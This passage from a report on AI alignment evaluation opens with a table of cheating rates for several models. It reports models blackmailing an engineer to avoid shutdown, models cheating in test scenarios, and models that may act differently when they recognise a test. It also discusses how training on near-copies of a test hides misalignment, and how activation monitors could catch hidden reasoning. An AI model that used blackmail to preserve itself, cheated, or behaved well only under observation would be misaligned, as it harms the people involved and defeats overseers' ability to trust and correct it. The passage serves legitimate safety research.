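| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two OpenAI models are nearly equal, but Google's differ almost eightfold. Even the two Gemini 4 models, whose reports Gray Swan dated six days apart, differ by more than a factor of two. The company and the model generation are therefore both poor bases for a forecast.

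The average also doesn't show which scenarios a model cheats in. A rate of 8 percent could come entirely from two of the 25 scenarios, and the cheating would then be a much bigger problem for a company whose work resembles one of those two.

### From tested situations to new ones

Training against a test can lower the measured failure rate without making the model much safer elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22 percent of runs. The team generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided unethical means, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to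 about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

However, training on such dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. After a model has trained on close copies of the original test, a good score on that test is no longer evidence that the model behaves well in difficult situations in general.

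Training on a quite different set of conversations worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice instead of having to choose an action itself. Three million tokens of them lowered the misalignment rate on the original test as far as 85 million tokens of imitation dilemmas had, and the resulting model did best in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misalignment rate was 19 percent when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

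Production models showed the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitation dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even this score doesn't guarantee good behavior, because their tests may not cover every situation.

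Two models with identical alignment training can also adopt different values in new situations, depending on which documents they were trained on earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where they trained models on documents about the models' intended values before the usual alignment training.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Because researchers already knew how to measure these failures, the result is less informative about failures nobody has thought to test.

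Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Nanda (2025) mentions in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic has studied this problem in Claude Sonnet.

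Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. The forecast then uses the actual distribution, and developers can check whether new extremes still lie on the line. They would still have no warning of a failure that belongs to a separate pattern. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that read a model's activations, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only its text may miss the reasoning that leads to a failure.
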